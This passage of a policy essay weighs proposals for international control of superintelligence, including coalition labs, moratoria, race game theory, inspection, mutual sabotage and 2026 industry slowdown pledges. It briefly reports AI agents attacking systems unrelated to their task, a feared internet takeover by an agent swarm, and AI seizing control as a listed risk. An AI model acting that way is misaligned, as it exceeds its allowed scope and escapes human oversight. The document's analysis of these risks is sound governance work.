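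Under his draft treaty, members could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model could not do much AI research by itself. That limit is 1,000 times higher than MAGIC's. The same 1,000 H100s would need 79 years to reach it, and even 100,000 would need more than nine months, so anyone cheating would need a very large data centre. Countries outside the project that also kept to the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would end all AI-related trade with countries that refused. The arrangement would be temporary, and a permanent one would be due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

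The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks it is worth it because a project that is far ahead can stop for a few months at the most dangerous point without being overtaken. MAGIC would create that time by holding everyone back, while MacAskill's project would also gain some of it by outspending its rivals.

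He compares the coalition lab with three alternatives:

| Alternative | What the coalition lab would do better | What it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only project | Limit any one country's power; have more legitimacy; share benefits; perhaps have a larger lead | Move slowly; make poor decisions; leak more |
| Regulated companies | Reduce racing; leave more time for safety; guard secrets better | Concentrate power; innovate less |
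| A UN-led project | Be easier to set up; concede less to authoritarian states; avoid Security Council deadlock | Have less legitimacy; leave China out, which could cause racing or conflict |

MacAskill tentatively prefers the coalition lab. His main doubts are that nobody has governed anything this way before, that a committee of states may make bad decisions, and that well-regulated companies might leave power less concentrated.

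Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised the last worry in response to a public letter that called for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to Marketing AI Institute. He thought that a prohibition would end with a global body building it instead. Governments already have armies and police, and he said that giving a consortium of them sole control "sounds to me like the worst possible way to build superintelligence". MacAskill argues, however, that partners who fear one another will insist on checks, which makes a coalition less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy.

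Whether that answer works depends on the voting rules, and his are less secure than they look. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them, with 10% set aside for countries that keep to the limit and 23% for sale. Votes follow shares, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

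But companies may buy shares too, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold the remaining 77%, and the American part of that would be

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%.

This is just over two thirds, so the United States could win a major vote without any partner. Only the rule about six founders would prevent this, and the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves that rule out. Without it, the partners would be helping to pay for a project whose major votes the United States could win alone. Adding one sentence to the treaty would restore the rule.

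### Slow decisions and shared secrets

If MAGIC's moratorium held, nobody else would get ahead while its members argued, so delay would mainly postpone cures and other benefits. But China might be outside MacAskill's lab and working fast, so a long dispute over whether to release a model could use up the lead gained from the extra spending.

He deals with this partly by letting Washington decide most things. Pausing a training run is not on his list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably order or refuse a pause, within a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes. The other founders would have kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. Stopping could therefore be much quicker than releasing a model, as it should be for a dangerous technology. But the switches would also let a government in a trade dispute, or a hacker who got into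 its systems, shut down the project. Hausenloy and colleagues give MAGIC no voting rule, so it is unclear how its members would decide whether a model was safe enough to continue.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because each new member brings more people who could leak or steal. Under MAGIC, many countries would observe the ban, but only a small group of people would do the research. Even scientists from member states would see results only after the lab had vetted them. A country like China would then have to give up its own programme for a lab it couldn't fully inspect. MacAskill starts with a smaller group of countries, most of which already share secrets, but any country that provided more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board. If China accepted his invitation and bought 2%, its representative would be present when the founders discussed security.

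His technical safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founders a part of the key, so that unlocking them would take at least six founders. He says this may not be feasible. Part of the difficulty, according to Brundage, is that the protected areas of AI chips, which are the hardest to steal from, were too small to hold a full-sized model when he wrote. The weights would have to be decrypted to run the model, and whoever controlled the building where that happened would have a chance to copy them.

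Brundage also argues that the project must hide its weights but need not hide its existence, its rules or who can change the AI's goals. People arguing about secrecy often fail to separate the two. He wants outsiders to know these things and whistleblowers to expose any false claim by the leadership. He warns that too much secrecy would deprive the designers of useful criticism and make other countries think they were in a race. His distinction is useful but does not cover algorithms, which can leak in a conversation. He suggests that the lab try dividing them among separate teams, but admits that this could make outside trust impossible.

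### Where two early supporters now stand

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has publicly supported a joint lab for years. According to a listener's notes on an August 2024 podcast, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the final few years before AGI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

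At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He said "I think so" and described his old dream of "an international CERN equivalent for AI", where the best minds would take the final steps together, with philosophers and social scientists involved. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) also includes his caveat that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West is "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. The journalist Robert Wright said the offer was easy to make because nobody expected the others to accept.

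On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published a detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes an American standards body rather than a joint international lab. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision, and industry would provide most of the money. At first, developers of the strongest models would voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release, to be tested for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States, whatever country it came from. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

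In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that he wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year and that the heads of the other major labs broadly agreed. A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported growing support for the idea.

Hassabis's July plan keeps the slowdown, the scientific testing and the hope of shared international standards, but it has no joint laboratory, and the companies would go on building AGI separately. In January he said action by one country was no use without the rest of the world, but in July he asked one country to go first and hoped others would follow.

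The 2023 MAGIC paper says of its own plan that "the aim is not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". By November 2025 Andrea Miotti, one of its three authors, was calling for a ban in the Time article *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), which also used the ozone layer as its example. He now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. He set out the case at length in June 2026 in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), and repeated the demand in Time that September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026).

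The June article keeps much of the MAGIC plan. The United States would still ban superintelligence at home first and then seek a treaty, and governments would still rely on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Miotti adds satellite images of data centres to spot violations and sanctions to punish them. He also argues that the old worry about better algorithms gives governments a deadline, because within a few years superintelligence might need so little hardware that nobody could monitor it. The article proposes no compute limit or shared laboratory. MAGIC would have gone on to build more powerful AI once its scientists could show that it was safe, but Miotti now writes that no technical solution is in sight and wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

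## Would an international project end the race?

There are at least three races to superintelligence, and an institution that stops one can leave another running or even speed it up. This complicates the claim, common among supporters of a joint lab, that it would end the race. Companies compete for customers and investors. Allied governments compete for a share of the industry, as the European Union does when it helps its firms catch up with American ones. The United States and its allies also compete with China. In all three races, developers may cut safety work because they fear a rival will finish first.

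| Race | National project | Coalition lab | Universal lab with a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between companies | Ends it in the US, if the government absorbs or shuts down every leading lab | Ends it in member countries, if they limit training outside the lab | Ends it everywhere, if states enforce the ban |
| Between allied states | Leaves it, and may push allies to build their own | Ends it among members | Ends it |
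| Between the US and Chinese blocs | Leaves it, and probably speeds it up | Leaves it, unless China joins | Ends it, if China joins and nobody cheats |

The race between the American and Chinese blocs is the hardest to end. A government can end a race among its own companies by ordering them to stop, but nobody can give orders to both the US and Chinese governments.

### Why racing might defeat itself

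The usual case for racing assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and argue that they are strong reasons not to race.

A race to superintelligence could lead to war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps by hacking the data centres or with a limited conventional strike. The United States might avoid this if China did not grasp the stakes, but then there would be no need to race. It might keep the project secret, but a project using so much power and so many chips would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.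 Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing has more reason to attack.

Another reason is loss of control. If AI improved slowly, other countries would keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage probably requires very fast improvement, which would also give researchers the least time to learn how to control the system. If the project did succeed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

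Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back if the other did and would race only because it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is greater than one in nine. They infer that even very imperfect inspections could prevent a race.

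This conclusion depends heavily on the lone racer getting only 2. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might value sole possession at far more than 10. If nobody could verify an agreement, such a government would then gain by cheating at the expense of those that complied. Katzke and Futerman reply that rational leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, but rational leaders can still disagree about how large the danger is.

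In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also warn against racing, because the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. They are less sure about war because they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over ostensibly harmless research, though a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories could change that.

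They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips. Much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race comes from the American tech industry. If China isn't racing, a US national project could start the race it was meant to win. But Chinese companies are only months behind, so the Chinese government could start racing quickly if it decided to.

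### A two-state game

A small model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement turns on. Two states can build superintelligence together or race. Sole control is worth 100 to a state, a half share is worth 50 and being beaten is worth 0. If anyone loses control of the system, both states get −100. The joint lab works carefully and has a 5% chance of losing control, so each member can expect

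0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5.

A member that secretly races alone has a 0.8 chance of winning, and if it fails, neither state gains. If both race, each has an even chance. Racing carries a higher risk of losing control, *r*, so the expected payoffs are:

- to the cheat: (1 − *r*) × 0.8 × 100 − 100*r*
- to the state that stays in the lab while the other races: −100*r*
- to each state if both race: (1 − *r*) × 50 − 100*r*

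| | Race risk of 10% | Race risk of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay in the lab | 42.5 each | 42.5 each |
| One cheats | 62 to the cheat, −10 to the other | 8 to the cheat, −40 to the other |
| Both race | 35 each | −10 each |

If the risk from a race is 10%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 35, although both could have had 42.5 by cooperating. If the risk is 40%, it is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Cheating while the other state cooperates yields only 8, so a state should stay in the joint lab if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that the other will. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the race risk reaches about 21%, and expert estimates of the real risk differ by much more than that.

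Inspection can help even when the risk is low. If *p* is the cheat's chance of winning, cheating at 10% risk is worth 90*p* − 10, which is less than 42.5 when *p* is below about 0.58. To lower *p* from 0.8 to that level, inspectors would have to foil a little over a quarter of the secret projects that would otherwise succeed.

Disagreement about the risk can also ruin the agreement. Suppose Washington thinks the risk is 40% and Beijing thinks it is 10%. Washington would like to stay in the lab, but it can see that Beijing expects to gain by cheating, so Washington would race too, preferring −10 to −40.

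The model leaves out companies, other countries, war and the chance to punish cheating later, and it assumes that a joint lab would be safer. It scores being beaten as 0, but a state may see that outcome as much worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If being beaten also scores −100, a state at 40% risk needs 58% confidence in its partner instead of 47%.

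The two states are also unlikely to be equals. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning an open race at 10% risk, racing would be worth 62 to it. It would reject a half share of the benefits, even with perfect inspection, and want about 71%. China should accept the other 29%, which would be worth about 23 to it, because racing as the underdog would be worth only 8, though a proud and suspicious government might refuse.

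### The Baruch Plan

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States, presented his plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June. Under the plan, an international authority would run the dangerous work itself and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Violators would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

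A few days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Moscow also refused to give up its veto or let foreigners run and inspect so much of its industry. Meanwhile the United States kept making bombs and tested two at Bikini Atoll in July. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent.

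Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. Stalin had ordered a crash atomic programme in August 1945, so Soviet physicists were already racing to build a bomb during the negotiations.

The order of steps would be somewhat easier to settle for AI than it was for atomic weapons. Two governments could stop their largest training runs on the same day and restart them if the other cheated, whereas the United States could not have taken back atomic secrets after sharing them. But both governments would keep the models they had already trained, and the leader's would be better.

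### Could a member build it in secret?

In 1946 there were no spy satellites, so inspectors on the ground would have been the main check on Soviet promises. Satellites can now spot a large data centre. The 100,000 H100 chips that could reach MacAskill's limit within a year would draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, which is hard to hide completely. But a big aluminium smelter uses several times as much power, and satellite images can't show what a chip is calculating. Katzke and Futerman would therefore add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips.

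Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often exposes military secrets too. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that this describes AI in general, but they think superintelligence is different because its training runs would stand out and no economy depends on a system that does not exist yet.

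That argument was stronger in 2024. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so sees AI development up close, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. The coding agents that a bank rents could also do research for a secret project, perhaps in the same data centre. Inspectors might have to see what the agents were working on to tell the two uses apart, and companies and armies would hate that.

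Cheating will also get easier over time, since better algorithms will keep reducing the hardware that a secret project needs. Katzke and Futerman accept that training spread over many sites would make a ban harder to check as well. Inspection might therefore work for some years but not forever.

A joint lab, unlike a plain ban, would also teach its scientists the best methods in the world, and some would go home, where their governments could use what they knew in a secret project. MAGIC's rules on secrecy and divided work would limit this risk, but they would also make it harder for members to see what the lab was doing.

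### Sabotage instead of trust

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest a way to restrain rivals that needs much less trust. They argue that an American Manhattan Project would be too large to hide and that China would not wait for it to succeed. Their alternative is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which each power knows that the others will sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence. A rival could begin by spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and finally bomb the data centres. To keep such a fight limited, they want governments to spell out these steps in advance and build data centres away from cities.

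In the two-state game, the threat of sabotage, like inspection, lowers a lone racer's chance of winning. But Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make a fuller case against relying on sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly hidden, so a government could easily strike too late or attack a project that was never a threat.

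MAIM therefore seems to need much of the same monitoring as a treaty, but without the inspectors. It could still support a treaty, because a state that expects sabotage has less to gain from cheating.

### What Beijing has said

China's published positions give some support to an international project and almost none to a coalition lab. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, China says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI and that AI must stay under human control. It also opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains and forming exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. MacAskill's coalition, which would cut off AI-related trade with countries that refused its limit, looks very much like such a group. A universal moratorium would at least treat every country alike, but China would have to accept that its equal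 right to develop AI did not include building superintelligence at home.

Chinese officials also take loss of control seriously on paper. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, lists the risk that future AI could gather resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it would be a forum for coordinating rules and sharing technology, a much looser arrangement than a joint lab.

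Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. According to *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (People's Daily, 2026), he and Trump agreed to build a relationship of strategic stability. The phrase is vague, but Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists use similar language to describe a balance in which each power remains vulnerable to the other. An American monopoly on superintelligence would destroy that balance.

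The two governments also agreed to set up an AI safety channel, Fortune reported in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Amodei describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not let either side check whether the other was training a forbidden model.

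### Slowing down without a joint lab

By then the heads of the American labs had begun asking for a slower race. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

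Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He was worried by the speed of progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

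The evaluators could give each company better evidence that its rivals were keeping their promises, as inspectors would for states. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Agreeing on speed is harder, and Amodei says that some kinds of coordination would need government help for legal reasons.

Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. That is longer than the present American lead, so the companies would need either a larger lead or China's agreement to take the time. Amodei wants to pursue both by keeping export controls on chips while negotiating. The controls may make the negotiations harder, since Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold it back.

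Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid to capture the regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares. The White House still mostly left the companies to police themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. Its terms were summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

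Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 to make slowing down compulsory. It has not become law. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A broad list of precursors could cover products already on sale, as the headline suggests.

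The bill would end the race among companies in the United States more surely than any voluntary promise, but it could not bind China. It could be the first step towards a treaty, as Miotti hopes, or it could give China the lead if no treaty followed. In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In his second essay, published the same month, Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Casar and Amodei disagree about most of the bill, but a compromise on recursive self-improvement looks possible.
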